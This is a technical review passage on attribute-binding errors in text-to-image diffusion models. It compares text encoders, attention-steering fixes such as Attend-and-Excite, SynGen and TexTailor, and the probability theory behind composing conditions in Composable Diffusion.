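T5 is trained to fill gaps in text. Filling a gap in a passage about a red cube and a blue sphere often requires tracking which object is which colour, so this training rewards binding, while CLIP's does not. *oboro* describes CLIP as supplying concepts and style in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and T5 as supplying syntax, spatial relations and spelling.

Zarei and colleagues found a difference between the encoders that fits this account. When CLIP encoded "a green bench and a red car", the word "green" contributed heavily to the vector for "car" in the last layer. In T5, the contributions mostly went to the right nouns. Over 1,362 prompts of this form, the error occurred in more layers of CLIP than of T5, even though the researchers checked both nouns in T5 and only the second in CLIP.

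The cleanest comparison comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 image models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2 on the same 46 million images, and changed only the text encoder and the way of extracting its vectors. GPT-4o judged how well the images fitted 1,600 prompts. Here are some of the scores for attributes and for differentiation, which covers prompts that tell apart objects of the same kind:

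| Encoder | Attributes | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 0.612 | 0.425 |
| T5-XXL | 0.737 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B, last layer | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| Mistral-7B, average of all layers | 0.774 | 0.706 |
| bge-Gemma2, average of all layers | 0.787 | 0.744 |

Mistral-7B is an ordinary language model, and bge-Gemma2 is a version of Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned to produce embeddings. With the usual practice of taking only the last layer, the language models did worse than T5. Averaging across layers helped, according to Wang and colleagues, because different layers capture different aspects of language.

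CLIP did worst by a wide margin, especially on differentiation, the skill closer to binding. However, this CLIP encoder has 354 million parameters to T5's 4.7 billion. It also cuts off its input at 77 tokens, which matters because Wang and colleagues had used a language model to lengthen their prompts. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP is a worse encoder for this purpose, but not how much of the gap comes from contrastive training.

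Newer image networks may not need much of what a better encoder offers. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder's output with vectors that encode each word and its position but nothing about the rest of the prompt. For "red" as the second token, they averaged the vectors of "red" over unrelated sentences in which it was also the second token. With these vectors, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 produced images that an automatic judge rated about as good as the originals, including on attribute binding. The models also distinguished "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box".

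This seems to conflict with a result from Wang and colleagues. Their model scored only 0.372 on attributes when it used vectors from Mistral's first layer, which are close to bare word vectors. A likely explanation is that their image network is a U-Net, an older type that takes in the text but doesn't process it further. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are transformers that pass text and image tokens through the same attention layers, so the words can still influence one another. Mistral's earliest vectors probably also lack information about word order, which the vectors of Spingarn and colleagues contain.

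### Present but misaligned

Binding errors persist in models that already have T5. Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORCA* that the prompt's structure reaches the image network in a form shaped by language, and that the denoising loss does not directly reward linking that structure to visual features. They add a second loss during training. It subtracts the CLIP vector from a learned projection of the T5 vector to isolate what T5 adds, then uses the difference to choose which part of the image network's internal state should match the features of DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without captions. The generation procedure does not change.

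Hemmat and colleagues' method raised the GenEval score for colour attribution from 2.3% to 6.8% in small models trained from scratch on COCO. They present this threefold gain as a sign that the method acts on binding. The largest absolute gain, however, was on single coloured objects, from 43% to 64%, where there is nothing to bind. A better comparison is REPA, an earlier method that aligns the network with the same kind of visual features but ignores the prompt. It reached 62% on single coloured objects but only 3.0% on colour attribution. The link to the prompt may therefore help a little with binding, though the models still fail at colour attribution more than nine times in ten.

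Hemmat and colleagues' test of the T5–CLIP difference itself is less informative. Replacing the difference with T5 alone or CLIP alone gave worse FID scores, but FID measures realism, not whether colours are on the right objects. They also trained each configuration only once and did not test large models such as Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. Misalignment is plausible, especially given the CLIP results above, but this test is weak evidence for it in current systems.

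In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) added the same controls to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP as its text encoder, and Sana, which uses the language model Gemma 2. Without these controls, Stable Diffusion scored 0.38 for colour on T2I-CompBench++ and Sana scored 0.68.

One control adds a preface to the prompt, so that "a blue banana and a green vase" is preceded by "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase." Removing this preface lowered Sana's colour score by 0.065 and Stable Diffusion's by 0.021. Another control steers attention toward the left or right half of the picture. Removing it lowered Stable Diffusion's score by 0.030 and Sana's by an insignificant 0.006. In a separate test on ambiguous sentences ("the boy looks at the girl with a telescope"), leaving out a clarifying paraphrase lowered Sana's score by 18 percentage points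 and Stable Diffusion's by an insignificant 4.

Yamaki and colleagues suggest that a strong encoder can use a written instruction, while a weak one leaves the model more dependent on direct steering. The pattern is weaker for shape, where removing the preface lowered Sana's score by 0.044 and Stable Diffusion's by 0.035. The two image networks also differ, so the results can't be attributed to the encoder alone. Gemma 2 did not solve the problem of position, since Sana's spatial score fell by 0.122 without a control that pushes objects into the requested arrangement.

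### The encoder's share

In older systems that pair CLIP with a U-Net, the encoder probably causes about half of the colour errors. Zarei and colleagues' ideal vectors closed about 60% of the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4's colour score and a perfect score, but only about a third of the gap for shape. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, switching from CLIP to the best language model closed about 45% of the gap on attributes. These fractions are rough because the scores are graded and come from automatic judges, and the 60% is an upper limit for the reason given earlier.

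The text encoder probably causes a much smaller share of binding errors in transformer-based models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. If their image networks can work out which colour goes with which object from separate words and their order, most of the remaining binding errors must come from the image network.

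## Attention, misplaced attributes and the fixes that act on attention

Stable Diffusion's image network reads the prompt only through its cross-attention layers, so that is the obvious place to look for misplaced colours. Such a layer computes a query vector for each patch of the unfinished image, and a key vector and a value vector for each token of the prompt. With these vectors as the rows of three matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ for the length of a query, the layer computes

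$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

The entry $A[i,n]$ is the weight of token $n$ for patch $i$. The softmax makes each patch's weights sum to one, so each row of $AV$ is a weighted average of the value vectors.

Column $n$ of $A$ is the attention map for token $n$. It has one number for each patch, and arranging these numbers in the shape of the picture shows where the token has influence. Stable Diffusion has cross-attention layers at several resolutions, from 64 by 64 patches down to 8 by 8. Most of the methods below use the 16 by 16 maps, which earlier work found to contain the most semantic information.

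### Two faults in the maps

In a correct picture of "a red cube and a blue sphere", the attention maps for "red" and "cube" are strong in one region and those for "blue" and "sphere" in another. The weights at each patch sum to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. If attention to "sphere" is weak in every patch, no sphere appears. Chefer and colleagues show this with a prompt for a cat and a frog that produced only the cat. The cat's map matched its position, but the frog's map was strongest in unrelated places. Because a missing object still has a map, a map alone doesn't show whether the object is in the picture.

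A colour appears in the wrong place when its attention map covers the wrong patches. For the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere on a table", the model swaps the colours if attention to "blue" is strong on the cube's patches and attention to "red" is strong on the sphere's. If attention to "red" covers the table as well as the cube, red leaks onto the table.

The colours can still be wrong when the attention maps are correct. If the text encoder has mixed the two phrases, the value vector for "sphere" can contain some red, and the sphere's patches then receive red even though they attend to the right word.

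### Attend-and-Excite

One could try to bring back a missing sphere by multiplying its map by two. An image-editing method called Prompt-to-Prompt does this kind of re-weighting, and Chefer and colleagues found that it often fails to restore a missing object. A missing object has no region of its own, so amplifying its map only strengthens it in the wrong places. Attend-and-Excite therefore changes the noisy image, and the network's attention changes as a result. One denoising step goes like this:

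1. Run the network on the noisy image $z$ with the prompt, and average the 16 by 16 maps over layers and heads (the parallel copies of attention within a layer).
2. Discard the token that marks the start of the text, which always takes a large weight, and apply the softmax again to the remaining tokens.
3. Smooth the map $A^s$ of each subject word $s$, so that the value at one patch also depends on its neighbours.
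4. Compute the loss, which depends only on the most neglected subject word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_s \left(1 - \max_i A^s[i]\right)$$

5. Shift the noisy image a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $z' = z - \alpha \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$.
6. Run the network again on $z'$ and take the ordinary denoising step from there.

If the attention map for "cube" peaks at 0.7 and the map for "sphere" peaks at 0.2, the two terms are 0.3 and 0.8. The loss is the larger term, 0.8, so the shift strengthens only the sphere. At a later step the cube may be the weaker one, and the shift then strengthens the cube.

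The smoothing keeps a single patch of high attention from satisfying the loss. Without it, for the prompt "a rabbit with a crown", attention to the word "crown" reached a very high value on a small spot on the rabbit's head, and no full crown appeared.

One shift per step is sometimes too little, because an object whose word gets hardly any attention early on will not appear. At steps 0, 10 and 20, the program repeats the shift up to 20 times, until every subject word has a maximum attention value of at least 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The thresholds rise gradually because many shifts at once can make the noisy image unlike anything in the network's training data, which produces an incoherent picture. The method stops shifting the image at step 25, and in tests later shifts only added artefacts.

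Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 276 prompts built from 12 animals, 12 objects and 11 colours. Of these, 66 paired two animals ("a cat and a dog"), 66 paired two coloured objects, and 144 paired an animal with a coloured object. Every method generated 64 images per prompt from the same random starting points. A captioning model then described each image, and CLIP measured how similar the description was to the prompt. Similarity rose from 0.767 to 0.806 for animal pairs, from 0.765 to 0.811 for coloured objects, and from 0.793 to 0.830 for mixed prompts.

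CLIP is poor at telling which colour belongs to which object, so these gains are better evidence that missing objects came back than that colours moved to the right place. The results were clearer in a user study where 65 people chose the best of four methods on 30 prompts. Attend-and-Excite received 91% of the votes for animal pairs, 78% for mixed prompts and 77% for coloured objects, while Stable Diffusion on its own received between 2% and 14%. The best of four sets of images can still be wrong, however, so these percentages are not success rates.

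The Attend-and-Excite loss has no term for colours, yet colour accuracy improved somewhat. Chefer and colleagues explain that in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the vector for "cat", so restoring a missing cat tends to restore its colour too. In the human count from the Magnet experiments, Attend-and-Excite also helped more with missing objects than with colours, which fits this explanation.

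### Structured Diffusion Guidance, SynGen and Divide & Bind

Structured Diffusion Guidance, the slightly earlier method of Feng and colleagues, uses no loss and does not update the noisy image. It parses the prompt into noun phrases and encodes each one separately, so "blue" elsewhere in the prompt cannot affect the encoding of "red cube". It then computes attention for each phrase and averages the outputs. Chefer and colleagues found that its images were very similar to those of plain Stable Diffusion, and that its caption similarity was slightly lower on all three groups of prompts.

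SynGen, from *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023), keeps the gradient step of Attend-and-Excite but changes the loss. A parser finds which modifier belongs to which noun, and the loss aligns the attention maps of each pair, so that "red" and "cube" should cover the same patches. In human ratings on the Attend-and-Excite prompts, binding was correct in 95% of cases, against 59% for Stable Diffusion and 56% for Structured Diffusion Guidance. Improper binding fell from 69% to 24%. (One image can count as both, for instance when the cube is red and so is half the sphere.) Missing objects fell from 21% to 3%, although SynGen doesn't target them directly.

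The gains were smaller on ABC-6K, a set of more natural sentences, where correct binding rose from 53% to 64%. The rate of missing objects hardly changed, at 34% against 37%.

Li, Keuper and colleagues (2023), in *Divide & Bind Your Attention for Improved Generative Semantic Nursing*, started from a weakness of Attend-and-Excite. A single peak satisfies its loss, and another word can take that peak over. In one of their examples, "dog" had one strong region, "turtle" later took it over, and the picture showed a mixture of the two animals. Their loss therefore rewards a map with many sharp changes between neighbouring patches. It measures these with the total variation,

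$$TV(A^s) = \sum_{i,j} \left|A^s[i{+}1,j] - A^s[i,j]\right| + \left|A^s[i,j{+}1] - A^s[i,j]\right|$$

and raises it for the subject word where it is lowest. Several regions then become active for each word, so the dog still has a place if the turtle takes one of them. A second term lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the map of an attribute and the map of its object. This divergence measures how different two distributions are, and it is zero when they are the same.

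Li, Keuper and colleagues scored the images with TIFA, which asks a question-answering model about each picture and measures the share it answers correctly. On prompts with more than two objects, such as "one cat and two dogs", Stable Diffusion scored 0.647, Attend-and-Excite 0.755 and Divide & Bind 0.785. On real captions with attributes, the scores were 0.752, 0.798 and 0.805.

Adding the binding term barely changed these scores, which went from 0.876 to 0.877 on pairs of coloured objects. Li, Keuper and colleagues blame the metric. They show a pink car whose front has taken on the green of a balloon, and a question about whether the car is pink would probably still get a yes. Their point is fair, but they support it with examples rather than a count by human raters.

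### The older methods under one protocol

All of these methods date from 2022 and 2023, the time of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Yamaki and colleagues recently ran most of them again under one protocol, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Sana. Sana is a transformer, but it still has separate cross-attention, so the same losses apply. They also tested Predicated Diffusion, which turns the prompt into logical statements and treats attention map values as degrees of truth. For a modifier $M$ and its noun $N$, the statement is $\forall x.\, M(x) \leftrightarrow N(x)$, so "blue" holds at exactly the patches where "banana" does. For a noun that $M$ doesn't modify, it is $\forall x.\, M(x) \rightarrow \neg N(x)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of how true the statements are. Yamaki and colleagues' own method, CCG Diffusion, adds losses for position and number and also rewrites the prompt.

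These are graded scores on T2I-CompBench++, with Stable Diffusion first and Sana second in each cell:

| Method | Colour | Position (2D) | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.38 / 0.68 | 0.11 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.61 |
| Structured Diffusion Guidance | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.57 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
| SynGen | 0.71 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.61 |
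| Predicated Diffusion | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.62 |
| CCG Diffusion | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.63 |

Pairing words by grammar helps with colour, even on Sana, whose encoder is a language model. SynGen, which does this, closed 54% of the gap to a perfect colour score on Stable Diffusion and 38% on Sana. If Sana's encoder already represents which colour goes with which object, the image network is evidently not using all of that information.

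Structured Diffusion Guidance made Sana much worse at colour. Perhaps the vectors from Sana's language model depend so much on the whole sentence that encoding phrases separately harms the result. The method could also have been adapted badly, since none of the methods had an implementation for Sana and Yamaki and colleagues had to adapt each one.

A fix for one requirement does little for the others. SynGen had almost no effect on position or counting. A loss can improve position, as the CCG Diffusion row shows, but counting is harder to improve. The counting loss splits a noun's attention into as many separate regions as the prompt specifies, and removing it lowered the score by only 0.013 on Stable Diffusion and an insignificant 0.005 on Sana. Three bright regions in the attention map for "refrigerators" don't guarantee three refrigerators in the image. On the benchmark's complex prompts,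 which mix several kinds of requirement, CCG Diffusion raised the score from 0.30 to 0.35 on Stable Diffusion and from 0.37 to 0.38 on Sana.

### Transformers with joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image put text and image tokens into one sequence, in which every token attends to every other token, instead of using a separate cross-attention layer. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens (77 from CLIP and 256 from T5). Its attention map therefore has 4,429 rows and columns, and divides into four blocks according to which kind of token attends to which. The block within the image behaves much like the self-attention of older networks. The block that carries information from the text to the image behaves much like cross-attention, so each word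 still has a map over the image.

However, a patch now divides its attention among the 333 text tokens and all the other patches, so text makes up under 8% of the tokens it can attend to. A method called TACA gives the text more weight, by an amount that depends on the denoising step. In the tests reported in *TexTailor*, discussed below, it raised the colour score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only from 0.728 to 0.743.

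Joint attention also updates the text vectors in each block, along with the image, whereas every cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives the same vectors from the encoder. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) treats this as a distinctive difference from the older networks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that the text vectors carry information about the current state of the image, which later layers can use to refine it. If so, the vector for "sphere" halfway through the network may already reflect whether a sphere is forming.

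Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, use these changing vectors without any gradient steps. They first tested the blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image one at a time, on 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, by removing each block, setting its text vectors to zero, or doubling them. Zeroing the text vectors did more harm than removing the block, especially in the first 20 or so blocks, while the late blocks mostly affected fine detail. Doubling the text vectors in some of the early and middle blocks improved the images.

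The resulting method multiplies the text vectors by 1.5 in four of Stable Diffusion 3.5's 38 blocks, five of FLUX's 57 and five of Qwen-Image's 60. It can scale the vectors for the whole prompt or only for chosen words. Colour scores on T2I-CompBench++ rose from 0.73 to 0.81 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.73 to 0.78 for FLUX, and from 0.86 to 0.87 for Qwen-Image.

The factor and the number of blocks both matter. On FLUX, enhancing every block lowered the colour score to 0.24, and multiplying by 0.7 in the chosen blocks lowered it to 0.32. The choice of blocks matters less than one might expect, at least for colour. Enhancing five random blocks raised the score to 0.76 and gave more than half of the improvement from the five selected ones.

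GenEval's strict scores are less favourable on attribute binding. Colour attribution, the task with two objects in two colours, rose from 47.5% to 48.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (three more images in four hundred), from 44% to 47% on FLUX and from 73.3% to 79.8% on Qwen-Image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gained far more on position (23% to 39%) and on showing both requested objects (89% to 97%). Scaling up the text seems to make the network follow the prompt more closely in general, which helps with omissions more reliably than with swaps.

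On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3.5 gets one coloured object right 80.6% of the time. If two coloured objects failed independently, it would get both right about 65% of the time, but it does so 47.5% of the time. The same calculation gives an expected rate of 59% for FLUX, which reaches 44%, and 74% for Qwen-Image, which reaches 73%. By this measure, two coloured objects interfere with each other in the two older models but not in Qwen-Image. TexTailor widens the gap in Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it improves single coloured objects but barely improves pairs. GenEval's automatic judge is unreliable on recent models, so the exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful.

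### What repair without training proves

These fixes leave the model's weights unchanged. If a small adjustment makes the same network draw a frog beside the cat, the network could already draw that pair, but the plain prompt failed to produce it. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* states this conclusion in its title. Attend-and-Excite supports it well, because its loss uses only the highest attention value for a word. That value contains no information about what a frog looks like, so the frog's appearance has to come from the weights.

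For easy prompts the conclusion adds little. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives the right colour to most of the objects it draws, so some random starting points work without a fix. A successful fix is more informative when the unaided model fails from nearly every starting point. The published averages for Attend-and-Excite and Divide & Bind mix the two cases, so it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement comes from the harder prompts.

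The argument also depends on how much the gradient steps change the noisy image. With enough steps, an optimiser could probably force almost any picture out of a network, and the result would be little evidence of what the network can do with a prompt. In practice the steps are fairly small. Yamaki and colleagues limit each one to 2% of the length of the vector that represents the noisy image, or 6% for prompts with attributes such as colour or shape. But with Stable Diffusion they take about thirty of these steps per image, and the changes can add up.

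SynGen also adds outside information. Its parser determines that "red" goes with "cube", and the loss then imposes that pairing on the attention maps. Its success shows that the network can draw the right scene when it is given the pairing, but not whether the encoder failed to represent the pairing or the attention layers failed to use it. The whole-prompt version of TexTailor adds no such information, so it is a cleaner test of whether the prompt was simply too weak. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it helped a good deal with missing objects and position but very little with binding. Researchers have also found that small models trained on simple shapes can have abilities that the prompt doesn't elicit, which a later section covers.

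These fixes can strengthen one requirement and weaken another, much like the original problem. Li, Keuper and colleagues noticed that Attend-and-Excite sometimes dropped the setting, such as a library or a kitchen, which Stable Diffusion had drawn properly. Their similarity scores are consistent with this. For prompts with two animals in a scene, the score for the more neglected animal rose from 0.206 to 0.240, while the score for the whole prompt fell slightly from 0.348 to 0.344. TexTailor slightly lowered the automatic ratings of image quality on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and on FLUX it reduced the success rate for single objects from 99% to 97%.

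The gradient methods are also slow. On Chefer and colleagues' hardware, an image took 5.6 seconds with plain Stable Diffusion and 9.7 with Attend-and-Excite, or 15.4 when Attend-and-Excite needed the repeated shifts. CCG Diffusion takes 2.2 to 2.4 times as long as the unmodified models.

The fixes fail most clearly on unusual combinations. For "a pink chair and a gray apple", Divide & Bind could draw both a gray apple and a green one, the usual colour, in the same picture. Attend-and-Excite gave less realistic pictures of an elephant with a sombrero, in a style closer to painting, and Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the two rarely appearing together in real photographs. These failures are weaker evidence about what a model can draw than the successes are. A correct picture proves that the weights can produce it, but a wrong one may only mean that the fix adjusted the model in the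 wrong way.

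## Composing one condition at a time

The fixes to attention still give the network the whole prompt at once. Composable Diffusion, by Liu and colleagues, uses output composition, running the network separately for each condition and combining the results. The formula for combining them comes from probability theory, so we can work out when it should succeed.

### The product formula

Let $x$ be an image and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the conditions. Bayes' rule gives

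$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x)\, p(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid x)$$

Liu and colleagues assume that the conditions are independent given the image, so the last factor splits into $\prod_i p(c_i \mid x)$. For a finished picture this is a mild assumption. Anyone can see whether the picture contains a red cube, and hearing that it also contains a blue sphere adds nothing. Each factor is the implicit classifier from guidance, proportional to $p(x \mid c_i)/p(x)$, and substituting this yields the product formula:

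$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x \mid c_i)}{p(x)}$$

Each ratio measures how much more probable the image becomes when condition $i$ applies. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum of the differences that guidance uses, one per condition:

$$\hat{\epsilon}(z) = \epsilon(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left[\epsilon(z, c_i) - \epsilon(z)\right]$$

The weights $w_i$ set the strength of each condition, and when every weight is 1 the sum matches the product formula exactly. Each denoising step needs $n+1$ runs of the network. The last equation replaces the finished image $x$ with the noisy image $z$, which causes problems later.

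The method can exclude things too. For a wanted condition $c$ and an unwanted one $\tilde{c}$, Liu and colleagues divide by the probability of $\tilde{c}$ instead of multiplying, which gives

$$\hat{\epsilon}(z) = \epsilon(z) + w \left[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z, \tilde{c})\right]$$

They always pair a negation with a positive condition, because "not dark" on its own could mean a bright picture or random noise. Dividing by the chance that a picture is dark only approximates "not". Suppose one picture has a 1% chance of counting as dark and another a 50% chance. Their chances of not being dark are 99% and 50%, a ratio of about 2, but division favours the first picture by a factor of 50. The formula therefore keeps pushing towards brighter pictures even when the picture is already unlikely to count as dark.

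### Measured against the independence baseline

Liu and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects. They trained on 30,000 scenes of one to five objects, each labeled with the position of only one object. To ask for three objects, they composed three positions. They then used a classifier with 99% accuracy on real scenes to check whether each generated image had an object at every requested position. They ran similar tests on relations between objects ("a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder") and on photographs of faces, with smiling, glasses and gender as the attributes.

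The table gives the percentage of 5,000 generated images that met every condition. The independence baselines, in brackets, are powers of the single-condition rate.

| Task | One condition | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 86.4 | 59.2 (75) | 31.4 (65) |
| Object relations | 60.4 | 21.8 (36) | 2.8 (22) |
| Face attributes | 99.3 | 92.7 (99) | 68.9 (98) |

Every joint rate is below its baseline, and with three conditions the gap is large, so performance collapses by more than compounding error would explain. The faces are the closest match to tags on a document, because both combine several conditions on one item. Each attribute works almost perfectly alone, but nearly a third of the faces fail when there are three. Some of those tests also used negation, so the conjunction may not be the only cause.

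Composition still placed three objects correctly more often than the rival methods, the best of which succeeded 7.3% of the time. But the comparison is weak evidence about joint conditioning. The training labels described one object at a time, so no model could learn from them to take several positions at once. One rival, trained with GLIDE's code, placed even a single object correctly less than 1% of the time.

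Liu and colleagues also composed text prompts with OpenAI's released GLIDE model, and describe three kinds of failure:

- The underlying model lacks the concept. OpenAI had trained GLIDE to avoid drawing people, so "person" failed.
- The model confuses attributes. A request for a bear in a red forest produced a red bear. A single part that mentions both a bear and a red forest can still go wrong.
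- The composition itself fails, as with an object that should have the shape of a bird and the colour of a flower. This usually happened when both things belonged in the centre of the picture.

### A Gaussian example

The last kind of failure has a simple model. Suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, and without a prompt each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Condition $c_1$ moves the mean of the first number to 3, and $c_2$ moves the mean of the second to −1, while all variances stay at 1. In the product formula, each condition's ratio changes only its own number, so the result is centred at (3, −1) and satisfies both conditions.

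Now let both conditions act on the same number, with $c_1$ pulling it to 3 and $c_2$ to −1. The logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{(x-3)^2}{2} - \frac{(x+1)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2} = -\frac{(x-2)^2}{2} + \text{const}$$

This is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 2, which is the sum of the two shifts, $3 + (-1)$. The mean is one standard deviation from the first target and three from the second, so the distribution matches neither condition. If the distribution without a prompt were very broad, the product would still match neither condition, but its mean would be 1, the average of the two targets, and its variance would be one half.

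Weighting the conditions doesn't solve this. The centre is then at $3w_1 - w_2$. With $w_1 = 1$, setting $w_2 = 0$ puts the centre at 3 but removes the effect of the second condition. Setting $w_2 = -1$ negates the second condition and moves the centre to 4, further than the first condition alone would put it.

Something like the compromise appears in generated images. Given "a dog" and "the sky" as separate prompts, the composed version of GLIDE drew a cloud in the shape of a dog, while GLIDE given the single prompt "a dog and the sky" drew a dog under the sky. Neither separate prompt specified that the dog and the sky were two things, and a dog-shaped cloud fits both reasonably well.

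### Pictures that no part could produce

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic limit, which is that a product is zero wherever one of its factors is zero. Suppose every training picture contains exactly one object, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ each place an object in a different corner. A picture with two objects has probability zero under both $p(x \mid c_1)$ and $p(x \mid c_2)$, and so under their product. Dividing by $p(x)$ doesn't help, because $p(x)$ is zero there too. The formula computes the distribution of training-like pictures that satisfy both conditions, and in this example no such pictures exist.

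This limit does not apply to the scores in the table above. The training scenes had up to five objects, so the model had seen scenes with three, just without full labels. Liu and colleagues also show scenes with more than five objects, which the product formula alone can't justify. But networks don't learn exact zeros. When Bradley and colleagues trained a model on scenes of one to five objects, it sometimes drew six.

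They propose a different standard for a correct result, called projective composition. For each distribution $p_i$, one chooses a function $\Pi_i$ that extracts the aspect that matters, such as the pixels around a given position, or the style of a picture but not its content. A distribution $\hat{p}$ is a projective composition if, for every $i$, applying $\Pi_i$ to samples from $\hat{p}$ gives the same distribution as applying it to samples from $p_i$. A distribution of pictures with nine objects can meet this standard even if each $p_i$ produces only pictures with one.

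To achieve it, they replace the unconditional distribution in the product formula with a background distribution $p_b$ that one is free to choose:

$$\hat{p}(x) \propto p_b(x) \prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

They prove that this works if the pixels divide into separate regions $M_1, M_2, \dots$ that meet two requirements. Under each $p_i$, the pixels in $M_i$ must be independent of the rest, and the rest must follow the background distribution $p_b$. Under $p_b$, the regions must be independent of one another. Everything outside $M_i$ then cancels in the ratio $p_i/p_b$, and each region of the result follows its own $p_i$. This generalises the Gaussian case in which the conditions shifted different numbers. Under these assumptions, the ordinary denoising procedure also samples the result correctly.

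Bradley and colleagues tested the theory by composing up to nine object positions in CLEVR scenes. With single-object models and an empty scene as the background, composition worked for several objects but got worse as more were added, probably because objects cast shadows and hide one another, so their regions are not fully separate. The same models failed completely with the usual formula, which uses the unconditional model as the background. Here, that model generates one object in a random place. Requests for many objects often produced an empty scene.

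A small calculation shows how objects can vanish. Let each of $n$ numbers represent a position, with 1 for an object and 0 for none, and add normal noise to these values. Condition $i$ sets number $i$ to 1 and the others to 0. Now compose all $n$ conditions and consider only outcomes in which every position has the same value. With an all-zero background, the most probable value is 1, so every position has an object. With the unconditional distribution as the background, the most probable value is $1/n$, or 0.11 for nine objects, which is too low to produce an object at any position.

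The usual formula did work beyond five objects, with some artefacts, when the training scenes contained one to five objects and the label gave the position of one of them. In such cluttered scenes, a model conditioned on one object behaves much like the unconditional model everywhere else in the picture, so the unconditional model can serve as the background. Liu and colleagues used this set-up, which explains why their method could go beyond its training data. Ordinary photographs are also cluttered, which may be why the usual formula often works with text-to-image models.

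### Yellow, blue and red

The regions in the theorem can be colour channels as well as areas of the picture. An image file stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue light, so two conditions can act on different channels at the same place. Bradley and colleagues composed a model of yellow objects with models of other colours. This worked for blue, cyan and magenta, but not for red, green, brown or gray.

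Yellow objects differ from CLEVR's grey background mainly in the blue channel, where they are darker, while blue objects differ in the red and green channels, so yellow and blue change separate sets of values. A red object also changes the blue channel, so red and yellow pull the same values in different directions, as in the second Gaussian case. Red worked only with cyan.

In a simpler experiment with coloured squares, composing red with blue gave the requested red and blue squares, and occasionally a purple square where the two overlapped. Composing red with yellow always gave a single yellow square.

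The theory also covers more abstract aspects of an image. If some reversible transformation of the image separates the conditions into different sets of features, the formula produces the right distribution, even if the transformation is unknown. Style and content may be separate in this sense. In SDXL, "photo of a dog" composed well with "photo, with red hat" but not with "photo of a horse", since the dog and horse prompts both determine what the animal is.

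A correct distribution may still be very hard to sample. Red and yellow should compose in theory, because a simple transformation separates them, but in the experiments the more elaborate samplers failed too. Bradley and colleagues prove that the composed distribution can change abruptly as the noise level falls, even when each of the distributions being combined changes smoothly. A sampler that proceeds in small steps can then miss the correct distribution.

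### Sampling from the product

In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) had already found the sampling error caused by replacing $x$ with $z$. Denoising follows the scores of a distribution at successive noise levels, so sampling a product requires the score of the product after adding noise. Summing the individual scores instead gives the score of a product of distributions that each received noise separately.

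In the Gaussian example with the broad prior, the product of the two conditions has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises the variance to 1.5. If the noise is added to each condition first, each has variance 2 and their product has variance 1, so the summed score steers toward a distribution that is too narrow at this noise level. In the original example, where all variances were 1, both calculations give the same answer. Sampling is exact there, but the centre still ends up at 2, so better sampling can't help when conditions conflict.

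The summed scores are the correct scores of some sequence of distributions that ends at the desired product, so the remedy is to sample each distribution in that sequence properly. Du and colleagues do this with Langevin steps, each of which moves the image a little along the summed score and adds a little fresh noise. Their sampler takes several such steps at every noise level before lowering the noise. For more accuracy, it can also accept or reject each move at random according to how probable the new image is. This requires a network that outputs a log-probability (up to a constant) instead of only a score.

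In their CLEVR test, the share of pictures with every cube in the right place was:

| Sampler | 1 cube | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising | 70.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 57.4 |
| Best corrected sampler | 91.6 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |

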